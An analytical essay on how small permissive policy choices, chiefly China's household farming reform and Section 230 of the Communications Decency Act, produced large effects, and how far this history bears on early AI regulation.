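# Small Permissive Policy Choices with Very Large Consequences, and What They Suggest for Early AI Rules

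## What a small permissive choice is, and the argument drawn from such choices

Historians and policy writers sometimes trace a very large change back to a modest decision to let people do something. Three cases come up most often. Around 1980, Chinese officials allowed rural households to farm plots of collective land on their own account, and farm output rose quickly in the following years. In 1996, the United States Congress passed Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post, and the large social media companies grew up with that protection. Between the 1970s and the 1990s, American engineers and agencies published the early internet's protocols for anyone to use, spared data services certain telephone charges, and opened the network to commercial traffic.

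People now cite these cases in arguments about artificial intelligence. Brad Carson, a former congressman who heads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told a Senate committee in *Liability or Deniability* (2026) that AI puts Congress in a "structurally equivalent moment" to the one that produced Section 230. Defenders of Section 230 draw roughly the opposite lesson from the same history. Both sides rely on claims about cause, foresight and reversibility that are easy to confuse with one another, so it helps to define some terms first.

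### Permissions, and things that look like them

A permissive choice is a decision that lets people do something without asking first or without bearing a usual cost. It can take several forms. An authority may lift a ban, as when the American agency that ran the internet's backbone let commercial traffic onto it. It may grant an exemption, which leaves a rule in force for everyone else, as with the relief from telephone charges. It may create a liability shield, which leaves the harmful conduct unlawful but stops the victim from suing a particular party. Engineers may also set an open technical default, designing a system so that newcomers can join it or build on it without anyone's approval.

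The last form is the tolerated breach, where a rule stays in force but the person entitled to enforce it knowingly lets violations pass. In Slate's *Tolerated Use*, the law professor Tim Wu described a Harry Potter fan site with so many unlicensed characters and so much fan art that a lawyer could find hundreds of thousands of dollars in damages there. The site's operators knew that it survived only because J.K. Rowling and the film studio tolerated it. In an academic article of the same name, Wu (2008) proposed a "no action policy", a copyright owner's public promise not to sue over certain uses, which would turn the breach into an open permission. One change can pass through several forms. Chinese villagers divided up collective land while the rules still forbade it, some local officials ignored it, and the national leadership later lifted the ban.

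Private companies can make permissive choices too. Facebook served students at selected universities for years before it lifted its own restriction and admitted the general public in 2006. Sanders and Schneier (2025), in *Like Social Media, AI Requires Difficult Choices*, treat that decision as a pivotal moment for social media.

A single permissive choice is also much narrower than "permissionless innovation", the policy that the American writer Adam Thierer has popularized. In the Technology Liberation Front's *Does Permissionless Innovation Even Mean Anything* (2017), Thierer defines it as a general presumption that governments should allow experiments with new technologies and business models unless someone makes a compelling case that an invention will do serious harm. He adds that most people who use the phrase mean something milder, such as "don't rush to regulate." Accepting or rejecting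 that presumption does not settle whether a particular permission is wise.

A subsidy pays people to act and a mandate orders them to, whereas a permission removes an obstacle and leaves the result to whatever people turn out to want. An exemption from a charge is harder to classify, since a firm that saves a dollar is as well off as one that receives a dollar. But a legislature has to vote the money for a subsidy, and the budget caps it, while an exemption covers each new entrant without another vote, even if the number of entrants grows from ten to ten million. Someone still bears the burden of an exemption. Carson objects that under Section 230 it fell on the families of people whom the platforms harmed.

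Inattention is harder to separate from a tolerated breach, because in both cases nobody enforces anything. A breach is tolerated when someone who could have stopped it knew about it and let it continue. Sanders and Schneier list questions about privacy, liability and taxation that social media raised nearly twenty years ago, and call them "policy debates we did not have". If no official ever faced a question, nobody made a permissive choice, and any later harm or benefit came from a gap in the law. This matters for the argument about AI because an outcome credited to one law may really be due to the absence of several others.

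### Small in what sense?

People call these decisions small in at least four senses: they take few words, involve little money, attract little public attention, or have a narrow scope. Hardly any decision is small in all four.

Section 230 was small in its wording and its intended target. Its liability shield is one 26-word sentence that bars courts from treating a service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. Tech Policy Press's *Establishing Legal Incentives to Hold Big Tech Accountable* describes its target as the dial-up chatrooms, message boards and young online communities of the mid-1990s. Legally, though, it was a big step, because it closed off a whole category of lawsuit. Household farming in China cost the state little, but most Chinese people then lived in the countryside, so it changed how most of the country earned its living, and party leaders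 argued about it for several years. Anyone who says that a small choice had enormous consequences should say which kind of small they mean, because a large result is much less surprising if the choice was already large in scope.

The length and cost of a policy choice are poor guides to its eventual effect, and a ranking by the systems analyst Donella Meadows helps explain why. *Places to Intervene in a System* (1997) lists nine kinds of places to act on a complex system, in order of power. Numbers such as subsidies, taxes and standards came last, although Meadows guessed that they take up about 95% of everyone's attention. The rules of the system came fourth from the top. A parliament can change a rule in one sentence at no expense, yet argue for months over a budget and change little. Meadows allowed exceptions, since a number matters a great deal when it moves into a range that sets off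 a self-reinforcing loop.

Meadows called the powerful places in a system "leverage points". Applied to decisions, the term means one where a small change at the time makes a large difference later. Leverage can work in either direction. Meadows retold a favourite story of her teacher Jay Forrester, who would find the leverage point in a company and then discover that everyone there was already pushing it the wrong way.

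### Counterfactual effect

The counterfactual effect of a decision is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Suppose a town council lets traders hold a Saturday market in the main square. The market earns them £1 million a year and lasts thirty years, so the council might claim credit for £30 million. But suppose the next council, elected three years later, would have allowed the market anyway. Then the decision is responsible for only three years of trade, or £3 million. If the traders would have spent those three years in a field outside town, earning half as much, the decision's effect drops to £1.5 million, even though the market still earns £30 million in total.

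MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in a technical report for Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, name the parts of this calculation. Significance is the average value of a state of affairs per unit of time (here £1 million a year), and persistence is how long it lasts (thirty years). Contingency is how much of the resulting value depends on the particular choice (here a tenth, because the next council was ready to make the same choice). Praise for historic decisions usually rests on significance and persistence and leaves out contingency, because nobody can observe it.

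Some decisions are triggers, which set off an outcome that another event would soon have set off anyway. Others are causes in a stronger sense, because nothing else would have had the same effect. The assassination at Sarajevo in June 1914 is the standard example of a dispute over which kind an event was. In *Counterfactuals, History and Fiction*, the political scientist Lebow (2009) reports that until recently most historians thought Europe was so ready for war that year that some other event would have started it. Lebow thinks the war might not have happened at all if the archduke and his wife had lived. The same disagreement applies to all three cases here. Perhaps China's leaders, facing poor villages, would have freed the farmers within a few years whoever was in charge. Perhaps American courts would have worked out a tolerable rule for websites on their own, in which case Section 230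 should be compared with a different rule rather than with no rule at all.

Nobody can rerun history to settle this, and Lebow gives reasons to distrust intuition about it. Once an event has happened, people raise their estimate of how likely it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. Scholars add to the effect by piling up explanations for every major event until it seems inevitable. Lebow and a colleague, Richard Herrmann, interviewed politicians, diplomats and officers who had helped to end the Cold War. Almost all of them believed that it had to end when and how it did. They also insisted that the crucial steps they had taken part in could easily have gone otherwise without their skill, and they struggled when the interviewers pointed out the contradiction. The same caution applies to the recollections of people who drafted a famous permission.

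### The Collingridge dilemma

Even a decision with a large counterfactual effect is of limited use as a lesson unless someone can act on the lesson in time. The British scholar David Collingridge described this difficulty in a 1980 book. Early on, people can change a technology but do not know enough about its bad effects to justify doing so. Later they know, but "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). By then firms have invested in the technology, users have come to rely on it, and a constituency exists to defend it.

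Much of Collingridge's work beyond the dilemma is about remedies, and he did not conclude that control is hopeless. Genus and Stirling complain that writers constantly cite the dilemma but seldom engage with the rest of his work. He favoured decisions whose mistakes show up quickly and cost little to repair, and he advised keeping several technical options alive so that society never depends on one. He called the expense of applying a remedy to a mistaken decision its "control cost". Where nobody can estimate that cost beforehand, he preferred options with low fixed costs, because less money is wasted if the choice proves wrong.

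The record since 1980 is also better than the bleakest reading of the dilemma predicts. In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, the legal scholar Edward Parson argues that rich democracies have controlled many technological risks reasonably well, though often late. Millions of dirty cars, for example, reached the road before anyone cleaned them up. Control worked best where the harm occurred in a familiar way (a new engine still emits known pollutants), where engineers and regulators could build precaution into a few well-run facilities, as in aviation, and where the risk came from scientific research itself. It worked worst for newly discovered mechanisms of harm, for risks that depend on how people respond to an innovation, and for diffuse capabilities that nobody can define well. The risks of social media and general-purpose AI both depend on how people respond, and general-purpose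 AI is also a diffuse, poorly defined capability, so the dilemma is probably more severe for them than for car exhaust.

### The argument in four premises

Stated baldly, the reasoning from the historical cases to AI goes like this:

1. The permission caused the outcome. Without it, something very different would have happened.
2. People at the time could have recognised its leverage.
3. It was hard to undo.
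4. Early AI rules are choices of the same kind.

If all of this is true, legislators should take much more care over the first AI rules than the rules' length or cost would suggest. Which rules they should choose is a separate question. Carson wants Congress to refuse AI companies a broad immunity, and to override state AI laws only if it replaces them with a real federal framework. A 2026 paper from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, credits Section 230 with protecting speech and small platforms, and presents it as part of the solution as new technologies such as AI arrive. Both sides accept that Section 230 mattered a great deal, but they disagree about whether its effects were good.

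Reputation is weak evidence that a permission caused what followed. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Revisits Liability Law as Tech Industry Battles in Court* (2026) describes Section 230 as "widely credited" with creating today's online world, but a permission that was only a trigger would get the same credit. Comparing places gives better evidence. On the website of the investment firm a16z, Thierer argues that comparable innovation did not happen outside the United States because other regions regulate first and innovate later. That would be strong support if regulation were the only difference, but the United States also had a huge single market and plentiful venture capital. The premise that the permission caused the outcome would be doubtful if places without it reached a similar outcome at about the same time, if the growth began before the permission was granted, or if some other change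 in the same years could account for most of the growth.

On foresight, Carson's testimony undercuts his own argument. He says that Congress in 1996 "could not have imagined" a few websites controlling most public communication. Only 7% of Americans had internet access then, according to the Senate's copy of his testimony; a reprint, *Learning From Section 230*, cites the World Bank and puts it at 16%. If nobody could have imagined the result, nobody could have spotted the policy's leverage by predicting it. Predictions can fail even for trends that are already visible. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock point to more than a decade of forecasts that solar power would level off, while the industry grew by roughly 25% a year.

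A weaker version of the premise survives this. A legislator could notice, without foreseeing Facebook, that a clause was broad, had no end date and covered an industry nobody yet understood. By Genus and Stirling's account, Collingridge similarly thought that the knowledge that prevents big mistakes may concern a whole class of similar decisions, and so may be available before anyone knows much about a particular technology. Anyone who uses the Collingridge dilemma to show that permissions harden must also accept its other half, that early effects are unknowable, but the weaker version doesn't require predicting those effects. It would fail if many permissions with the same warning signs led to little, because the signs would then not help identify which permissions to worry about. The base rate therefore matters, meaning how often such permissions grow large among all comparable ones, including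 those nobody remembers.

Section 230 has stood for thirty years, and Carson calls its consequences "nearly uncorrectable", but survival alone does not show entrenchment, which means that a rule has become hard to change because people, firms and courts have adapted to it. A law may also last because enough people like it, or because its opponents cannot agree on a replacement. In Tech Policy Press's *Transcript Senate Commerce Hearing on 30 Years of Section 230*, lawmakers at the March 2026 hearing again say that they want to pare the law back. CSIS's *Four Lessons from Historical Tech Regulation to Aid AI Policymaking* describes something close to the second explanation. Democrats want to trim the immunity in ways that would probably lead platforms to remove more content, and Republicans want changes that would push them to remove less. Successful reversals would be more direct evidence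 against the claim that such rules are hard to undo, and some may be under way. Tech Policy Press's *Congress Should Pass AI Law to Reassure the Public* reports that the European Union's highest court has cut back the protection for services that apply algorithms to the information they carry, and that American courts have begun to get around Section 230 by treating addictive designs as defective products.

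Many AI rules are mandates, such as duties to publish safety plans or report incidents, and the history of permissions may be of little help in judging those. Carson's best example is a federal law that would override state AI laws and put nothing in their place. He argues that this amounts to an immunity, because it would take away the state liability and consumer-protection laws under which an injured person could sue. Such a law would in effect be a permission, so the comparison with Section 230 in 1996 seems fair. But the two cases differ in other ways. CSIS counts as many failures as successes in past technology regulation and warns that AI has challenges of its own, and Winter and Bullock expect AI to be unusually difficult to regulate, even compared with earlier technologies. At most about one American in six was online when Congress wrote Section 230, while Sanders and Schneier wrote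 in December 2025 that about half of Americans already used AI every day. The period in which rules are still easy to change may therefore be further along than the word "early" implies.

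## China's household responsibility system

Of the three historical cases, China's farm reform offers the best chance of measuring the effect of a permissive policy, because provinces switched to household farming at different times and the state recorded each province's harvest. Economists have argued over those figures for almost forty years, and their estimates of how much of the subsequent growth came from the switch range from almost none to half.

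### Farming for points

For most of the 1960s and 1970s, Chinese villagers worked in production teams of 20 to 30 neighbouring households, which were grouped into brigades and then communes. Justin Yifu Lin's *The Household Responsibility System in China's Rural Reform* (1989) describes how a team worked. The land belonged to the collective, and the state bought whatever the team grew beyond its basic needs, at less than the local market price. Members earned work points for each day's labour. At the end of the year, the team set aside tax and a welfare fund, shared out part of its income according to need, and divided the rest by work points.

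Suppose one household in a team of 25 weeds more carefully than usual, making the harvest worth 100 yuan more. If nobody records the extra work, the team splits the 100 yuan evenly and that household gets 4 yuan.

Work points were meant to prevent shirking, and in theory they could reward extra work with more than it produced. Suppose a team of 25 households earns 15,000 yuan and each household has 100 points, so each gets 600 yuan. If one household works a quarter harder, it adds 100 yuan to the harvest and collects 125 points. Its income rises by 148 yuan, to about 748, because the extra points also entitle it to some of what its neighbours grew. But the incentive works only if the team leader sees who did what. Farm work goes on for months over many acres, people keep changing tasks, and careless work often doesn't show until the harvest, when nobody can tell its effects from those of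 bad weather. Lin concludes that teams did little monitoring because it took too much effort.

The real incentive lay between these extremes. McMillan, Whalley and Zhu (1987) estimate in *Incentive Effects of Price Rises and Payment-System Changes on Chinese Agricultural Productivity* that peasants behaved as if they received about a third of the value of anything extra they produced.

Under a household contract, a family took over a plot, although the land stayed in collective ownership. The household owed the state taxes and a fixed delivery quota, owed its production team a contribution to welfare and investment funds, and kept or sold the rest. Because the quota did not rise with the harvest, the household kept 100 percent of any additional output. Families also decided how to divide their working time. An earlier, milder version set each household an output quota but left the team to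 distribute the crop. The version that spread across the country ended distribution by the team.

### From a secret pledge to Document No. 1

The permission came in stages over about four years. *Introduction of the Household Responsibility System in Contemporary China* (Meng, 2024) follows it from one level of government to the next. In June 1977, nine months after Mao Zedong's death, Wan Li became party secretary of Anhui, a very poor province in eastern China. Wan was a close ally of Deng Xiaoping, who would soon be the country's most powerful leader. That November the provincial committee issued six guidelines, one of which let teams contract to an individual any job that one person could do alone. During the drought of 1978, the committee agreed to "lend" villagers any land that the teams could not sow and to collect no grain tax on it. When a party official in Anhui's Feixi county wondered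 how to do this, somebody told him to do what they had done in 1961, when households had briefly farmed on their own after the famine.

In December 1978 the heads of 18 households in Xiaogang, the poorest team in its commune, secretly divided the team's land among themselves, which the rules forbade. They signed a pledge with fingerprints and seals, promising that each household would deliver its full quota to the state. They also pledged that if the authorities jailed the team's leaders, the other families would raise the leaders' children to the age of 18.

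The commune's party secretary heard about it and cut off their seed and fertiliser. His superior, the county secretary Chen Tingyuan, told him to let them carry on quietly, reasoning that one capitalist village could hardly matter in a county with more than 3,000 production teams. This was a very small permissive choice, covering only 20 families. Chen changed his mind when nearby teams began to copy Xiaogang, but more senior officials protected the village. The head of the prefecture allowed it to continue for three years, and Wan, visiting in January 1980, promised five. By then Xiaogang had harvested about 66 tonnes of grain in a single year, as much as in 1966 to 1970 combined. The village became famous for results like that, so it is a poor guide to what an average village gained.

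Beijing moved more slowly. A party decision of September 1979 still prohibited household farming, except for certain sideline products and for isolated households in remote mountains. In May 1980 Deng praised the results in two Anhui counties. That September a central directive, Document No. 75, accepted household contracts in poor areas as a way to feed people, but still treated collective farming as the future. Document No. 1 of 1982 was the first to recognise the contracts everywhere as a proper part of the socialist economy.

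By then a large part of the countryside had already switched, as Lin's national figures show:

| End of year | Production teams farming by household |
|---|---|
| 1979 | 1.0% |
| 1980 | 14.4% |
| 1981 | 45.1% |
| 1982 | 80.4% |
| 1983 | 97.9% |
| 1984 | 98.9% |

Estimates for 1981 are unreliable. Meng gives 32% for the end of that year, whereas Gibson, in *Aggregate and distributional impacts of China's household responsibility system*, says that two-thirds of teams had switched by the time Document No. 1 came out in early 1982. Several kinds of contract existed side by side, and local officials had reasons to under-report household farming while it was risky and over-report it once it was in favour. Even the lower figure means that nearly a third of teams had switched before the central government gave its general approval. The restriction of household farming to poor areas had little effect,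 and Lin reports that rich regions adopted it just as eagerly.

### How much of the growth did it cause?

According to Lin (1996), in *Agricultural Development and Reform in China*, grain production rose by 4.95% a year between 1978 and 1984, about twice the rate of the previous quarter-century. But the state had changed several other things at almost the same time. Sun and Chen, in *Measuring the Effects of Decollectivization on China's Agricultural Growth*, calculate that in 1979 the state raised the average price it paid for crops by 22%, and the price for sales above the quota by 41%. These increases gave farmers good reason to grow more whether or not their land was under contract.

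McMillan and colleagues separated the effect of higher crop prices from the effect of letting peasants keep a larger share of the crop. In their model, a peasant dislikes effort but likes income, so how hard the peasant works depends on the crop's price multiplied by the share kept. Doubling the price therefore has the same effect as doubling the share. Since they knew how far prices had risen, they could calculate the effect of prices alone and attribute the rest of the productivity gain to the larger share. Productivity rose by 37% between 1978 and 1984, and they attributed three-quarters of that to the new incentives and one-quarter to prices. However, the figure for incentives would also include any gains from better seed, newly opened markets and a better match of crops to land, and they acknowledge that their model overstates the advantage of household farming to the extent that any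 of these mattered.

Lin (1989) tested whether crop productivity rose faster between 1980 and 1983 in provinces where teams switched to household farming faster, after controlling for labour, land, tractors, fertiliser and permanent differences between provinces. A complete switch was associated with a productivity gain of about 15%. Since 83.5% of teams switched in those years, that implies a gain of about 13%, or half of the 26% growth in output. In a larger study, *Rural Reforms and Agricultural Growth in China* (1992), Lin tracked 28 provinces from 1970 to 1987 and again attributed about half of output growth to household farming, this time for 1978–84. Higher state prices also helped, mainly because farmers responded by using more inputs.

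The two approaches give closer results than their headline shares imply. McMillan and colleagues attribute three-quarters of a 37% productivity gain, or about 28 percentage points, to incentives. They put the total rise in output at just over 50%, so incentives account for roughly half of it in their estimate too.

Lin's claim that people worked harder has less support. He noted that the labour-days needed to grow an acre of wheat fell by 35% between 1980 and 1983, while harvests rose and tractors ploughed less land, and inferred that people were putting more effort into each day. Anthony Tang, the economist who wrote the published reply to the 1989 paper, suggested instead that families had reason to spend less time in the fields because rural workshops and factories were growing at "breathtaking" speed. Tang also doubted that household farming could have done so well without the earlier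 price reforms, since some socialist countries had long had private farms without notable results.

### The case against

The sharpest critics think household farming happened to arrive just as other investments raised output. Fertiliser is their best evidence. Gao (2017), in *Industrialization and China's Agricultural Development, 1949–1985*, shows that fertiliser use per mu (a fifteenth of a hectare) rose from 0.9 kilograms in 1965 to 3.95 in 1978 and 8.05 in 1984. Much of the new supply resulted from commune-era decisions. In *From Commune to Capitalism*, the economist Zhun Xu notes that China imported large fertiliser plants in 1973–74, which began production late in the decade. Hybrid rice, also a product of collective-era research, spread from about an eighth of rice fields in 1978 to more than a quarter in 1984. The weather also improved after several bad years in the late 1970s. Collective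 labour had dug many of the reservoirs and canals that household farmers later used.

Lin's regressions already controlled for the quantity of fertiliser, so the fertiliser objection alone does not overturn them. Xu's criticism of their timing is more serious. Lin compared the number of teams that had switched by the end of each year with that same year's harvest. A team that divided its land in November, after the harvest, would therefore be counted as if it had grown that year's crop under household farming. Sun and Chen report that when Xu reran the analysis with the previous year's adoption rate, the effect was no longer statistically significant.

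Sun and Chen also used the previous year's rate, but came to the opposite conclusion. They added better data on irrigation, machinery and weather. Because provinces had not switched at random, they used a province's droughts and floods in one year to predict how much it would switch, then looked at the following year's harvest. Their preferred estimate implies that a complete switch raised crop output by about 31%, compared with about 21% in Lin's 1992 study. Their method assumes that last year's drought affects this year's crop only by pushing villages towards household farming. That seems doubtful, since a village can also lose its seed grain and oxen in a drought.

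The results differ so much mainly because of how each study handles national trends. Xu, like Lin, let every year have its own nationwide effect, so only differences between provinces within a year could count as evidence. But almost the whole country switched to household farming in about three years, and Sun and Chen found that the calendar year alone accounts for 93% of the variation in the lagged adoption rate. With so little variation left, the method could easily miss a real effect, so Xu's null result is weak evidence of no effect. Sun and Chen dropped the year effects, which leaves more variation to work with but also credits household farming with any nationwide improvement that their other variables miss, so their figure is better read as an upper estimate.

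Other studies tend to find a smaller effect than Lin's. The economist Chris Bramall found that grain yields in Sichuan grew no faster in counties that switched early than in counties that switched late. In *Chinese Land Reform in Long-Run Perspective* (2004), he called the land redistribution around 1950 ineffectual and the reform of 1981–83 "equally ineffectual". The Sichuan comparison is useful because all the counties faced the same prices and national policies. But it could mislead if poor counties with little to gain switched first, as the central documents encouraged them to. Sun and Chen list other estimates. Carol Carolus attributed no more than 20% of the rise in crop value to household farming, Shenggen Fan attributed 27% of output growth to institutional change, and Jikun Huang and Scott Rozelle attributed 30% of the growth in rice yields to it and nearly 40% to new technology.

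Gibson's more recent study used two newer methods. The first compared China with a weighted average of other countries, chiefly Thailand, Myanmar, Indonesia and India, with the weights chosen to match China's food supply before 1978. From then until 2000, China's food supply averaged 330 more calories per person per day than the comparison group's, a gap of 15%. Only 4% of the placebo tests, which repeated the comparison as if another country had carried out the reform, gave a larger gap. But the gap reflects everything China did differently after 1978, including the price rises.

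Gibson compared 25 provinces from 1979 to 1984 and found that a complete switch to household farming, by itself, raised grain output per person by 26%, or by 53% after counting the benefits to neighbouring provinces. The larger figure is hard to believe. Lin's growth rates imply that grain output per person rose by only about 23% between 1978 and 1984, so for the 53% to be right, output per person would have had to fall steeply without the reform, even as fertiliser use doubled. Gibson also matches each year's adoption with the same year's harvest, which leaves the study open to Xu's objection about timing.

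The sharp fall in grain yield growth after 1984 doesn't show whether household farming had achieved much, though critics often treat it as proof that it had achieved little. If families had been holding back effort before the reform and then stopped, output would jump once and afterwards grow only as fast as inputs and technology allowed. Lin himself calls the gain mainly a one-off.

Most of this evidence is consistent with household contracts having contributed between a fifth and a half of output growth, and the middle of that range seems likelier than either end. Even with a perfect study, it would be hard to give a single number, because each cause increased the effect of the others. Fertiliser is worth more to a farmer who spreads it carefully, and careful work is worth more when crops sell at a higher price. Household contracts in 1965, when a plot received less than a quarter of the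 fertiliser it would get in 1978, might have added much less grain.

### Permission, then pressure

Lin writes that villagers devised the system without the central government's knowledge and that it spread spontaneously, "because of its merits". Xu, in *The Political Economy of Decollectivization in China*, calls this a myth and uses official provincial records to show how hard the centre pushed for the change. In Yunnan, only 3.5% of teams had switched by March 1981. The provincial leadership held a meeting in May to "unify thoughts", campaigned for household farming in November, and had converted more than half of the teams by the end of the year. Zhejiang went from under 40% in June 1982 to over 90% the following April, after a series of meetings to correct officials' "leftist errors". Fujian sent more than 10,000 people into the countryside to carry out the change. Du Runsheng, an architect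 of the national policy, recalled in his memoirs that five provinces accepted household farming only after the centre had replaced their leaders.

A permission becomes a mandate once officials lose their posts for declining it. The change was gradual, but the pressure was strongest from 1982 onwards, and by early 1983 the centre was pressing the remaining provinces to switch. The table of adoption therefore combines voluntary switching with switching under pressure. The 14% of teams that had switched by the end of 1980 mostly did so against national policy or at its edges, under local protection, so their choice is good evidence of what those villagers wanted. The rise from 80% to 98% is much weaker evidence. Xu cites a survey in which at least a third of peasants had considerable reservations, and Gibson mentions teams that turned down household quotas when they had the chance. In the mechanised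 north-east, villagers worried about how they would go on sharing the commune's machines.

Xu's evidence does not show that the early movement was a fiction. Meng's account, in which villagers, local officials and national leaders all contributed, fits the record better than either extreme. Villagers had tried household farming before, and the state had suppressed it, though one village in Guizhou kept it going in secret for more than ten years. Villagers had therefore wanted household farming long before 1978, and after that officials let them do it.

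This makes Xiaogang's own permission look like a trigger. Feixi county was experimenting at about the same time, the leaders of Sichuan, Guizhou and Guangdong also backed reform, and some other village would probably have become the model if Chen Tingyuan had stopped Xiaogang. The tolerance of Wan and Deng probably made a much larger difference. Wan later said that opponents could still have stopped the reform in the spring of 1980 if Deng had not spoken up. Participants tend to exaggerate how much depended on them and their friends, as Lebow found with the politicians who ended the Cold War, but the earlier suppression of household farming gives Wan's claim some independent support. A more hostile leadership could have delayed household farming by years. It is harder to say whether such a leadership could have prevented it for decades, since any government after Mao had to find a way to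 feed the countryside.

The most important decision was therefore a major political one. It reversed twenty years of national policy, and leaders risked their careers on it.

### Factories and migrants

Many writers credit household farming with effects well beyond grain production. Meng (2024), in *China's Household Responsibility System in Contemporary China II*, says that it helped rural industry, urbanisation and private enterprise to develop. This is plausible because, by Lin's figures, an acre of wheat took about 155 labour-days in 1980 and 80 in 1986, and families who no longer answered to a team leader could put the spare time to other uses. Gibson counts freeing rural workers to look for jobs in the cities among the reform's lasting contributions. According to *From Commune to Capitalism*, China had more than 280 million migrant workers by 2016.

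Household farming freed up labor, but farmers could take factory jobs only if there were factories and they were allowed to go there. China restricted migration throughout the early 1980s. Document No. 1 of 1984, a separate permissive choice, relaxed the rules by letting farmers settle in market towns for work or business if they supplied their own grain. Officials also promoted rural industry directly, and some of the firms had begun as collective enterprises under the communes. As Tang's reply to Lin implied, new workshops probably drew people off the land as well as employing those whom household farming had released.

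Household farming may have mattered as much for its effect on politics as for its effect on labour. Lin writes that its success greatly encouraged the moderate leaders, who began market reforms in the cities at the end of 1984. If Lin is right, allowing household farming made later permissions more likely. It deserves only part of the credit for them, because each later step needed its own decision and had its own opponents. Giving each permission full credit would count the 280 million migrants several times, once for the land contracts, again for the right to settle in towns, and again for the opening of the cities to private business.

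## Section 230 and liability for users' posts

Section 230 became law across the United States on 8 February 1996, so researchers cannot compare parts of the country as they did with Chinese provinces. To find out what it changed, they have to compare the United States with other countries, or with the rules American judges would have developed without it. The second comparison requires some legal background, because judges had been deciding who was liable for other people's words long before websites existed.

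### Bookshops, newspapers and Prodigy

Intermediary liability is a service's legal responsibility for what its users say or do through it. *Free Speech Savior or Shield for Scoundrels* (Ardia, 2010) describes the types of intermediary that American courts recognised before the internet. A newspaper or book publisher is liable for a defamatory statement (a false one that damages someone's reputation) much as if it had written the words itself, because it chose to print them. A distributor, such as a bookshop or library, is liable only if it knew or had reason to know that the material was defamatory, and it must stop supplying the material once it knows. Telephone and telegraph companies are almost never liable for the messages they carry.

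The first online services did not fit neatly into any of these types. CompuServe offered about 150 forums, and an outside contractor ran one that carried a gossipy newsletter called Rumorville. In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), a competitor sued over what Rumorville had published about it. CompuServe did not review the newsletter before it appeared, so a federal judge treated the company as a distributor. CompuServe won because it neither knew nor had reason to know about the statements.

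Four years later the brokerage firm Stratton Oakmont sued Prodigy, a rival service, over anonymous posts on its "Money Talk" board that accused the firm of fraud. Prodigy marketed itself as a family-friendly network and had content guidelines, board moderators and software that screened for offensive language. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), a New York trial judge ruled that this editorial control made Prodigy a publisher, responsible for everything on the board.

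The two rulings together gave services an incentive not to moderate posts. Suppose two services each carry 10,000 posts a day, ten of them defamatory. The first never looks at its posts, so it counts as a distributor and isn't liable for any of the ten until somebody complains. The second finds and deletes eight, which makes it a publisher, so it is liable for the two it missed even if nobody complains. The judge in the Prodigy case expected customers to pay enough for a cleaner service to cover the extra risk, but he also suggested that Prodigy could avoid liability by becoming more passive.

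The case did less damage to Prodigy than later accounts imply. Christopher Cox, who co-wrote Section 230, told Congress that the court had held the company liable for $200 million. *Don't Shoot the Message Board* (Masnick, 2019) reprints his testimony. According to Ardia, $200 million was the sum Stratton Oakmont had claimed, and the firm dropped the case in exchange for an apology.

### The text

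Cox read about the Prodigy ruling on a flight to Washington and had outlined a bill by the time he landed. That summer, as he recounts in *Section 230*, Congress was also considering a proposal by Senator James Exon to make it a crime to post anything indecent where a minor could see it. The Senate had adopted the idea by 84 votes to 16. Cox and Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, wrote their bill as an alternative. They wanted to get companies to filter their own services by removing the legal penalty for doing so. Congress put both measures into the same telecommunications act. The Supreme Court struck down the indecency rules in 1997 and left Section 230 in force.

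Section 230's protections are in subsection (c). Paragraph (c)(1) is the 26-word sentence about publishers and speakers. Paragraph (c)(2) protects a service that in good faith restricts material it considers obscene, violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable", even if the First Amendment would stop the government from banning the same material. If a user posts a lie about a neighbour, (c)(1) blocks the neighbour's suit against the service, though the neighbour can still sue the user. If the service deletes the post, (c)(2) blocks a suit by the user. Section 230 does not affect federal criminal law or intellectual property law. Copyright is governed by a separate 1998 statute, which protects a service only if it removes infringing material when notified.

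Cox and Wyden wanted to encourage moderation, but the paragraph about moderation, (c)(2), has produced few cases. Ardia collected all 184 court decisions that applied the section between 1996 and September 2009, and lists only a dozen that involved (c)(2). Most of the law's effect therefore depends on the first paragraph, (c)(1), and especially on how broadly judges read the word "publisher".

### Zeran's phone calls

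In April 1995, six days after the bombing of a federal building in Oklahoma City, someone used an America Online (AOL) bulletin board to advertise T-shirts joking about the attack. The post told buyers to call "Ken" at the home number of Kenneth Zeran, a Seattle businessman who knew nothing about it. Zeran could not change the number because he ran his business from home. He phoned AOL, which promised to delete the post, but more advertisements appeared over the following days. By the end of the month he was getting an abusive call about every two minutes. Then a radio announcer in Oklahoma City read the first post on air and urged listeners to call.

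Zeran sued AOL for removing the posts too slowly, refusing to publish a retraction and failing to screen for new ones. He accepted that Section 230 stopped courts from treating AOL as a publisher. But he argued that a distributor is liable for a defamatory statement it knows about, and that he had told AOL about the posts.

In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), the Fourth Circuit assumed for the sake of argument that Zeran had given proper notice, but still ruled against him. It held that distributor liability was "merely a subset" of publisher liability, reasoning that defamation requires publication and that a company deciding whether to keep a post up after a complaint is making a publisher's decision.

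They also argued that a service facing liability after notice would have to investigate each complaint quickly and make a legal judgment about it. Since it could lose money by leaving a post up but never by taking one down, it would tend to delete whatever anyone complained about, true or false, and people could silence their critics by sending an email. Moderators who searched for bad posts would only add to the posts the company knew about and could be liable for.

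The ruling changed what a service risked, as the different rules show:

| Rule | Before anyone complains | After a complaint |
|---|---|---|
| *Cubby*, for a service that does not moderate | Not liable | Possibly liable |
| *Stratton Oakmont*, for a service that does | Liable | Liable |
| Section 230 as Zeran read it | Not liable | Possibly liable |
| Section 230 as the court read it | Not liable | Not liable |

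Zeran's reading would have removed most of the perverse incentive that prompted Cox to write the bill. It is also close to the rule the European Union adopted in 2000, which protects a service only if it lacks actual knowledge of unlawful content and removes it after reasonable notice. The difference between American and European law on defamatory posts therefore comes largely from the last row of the table.

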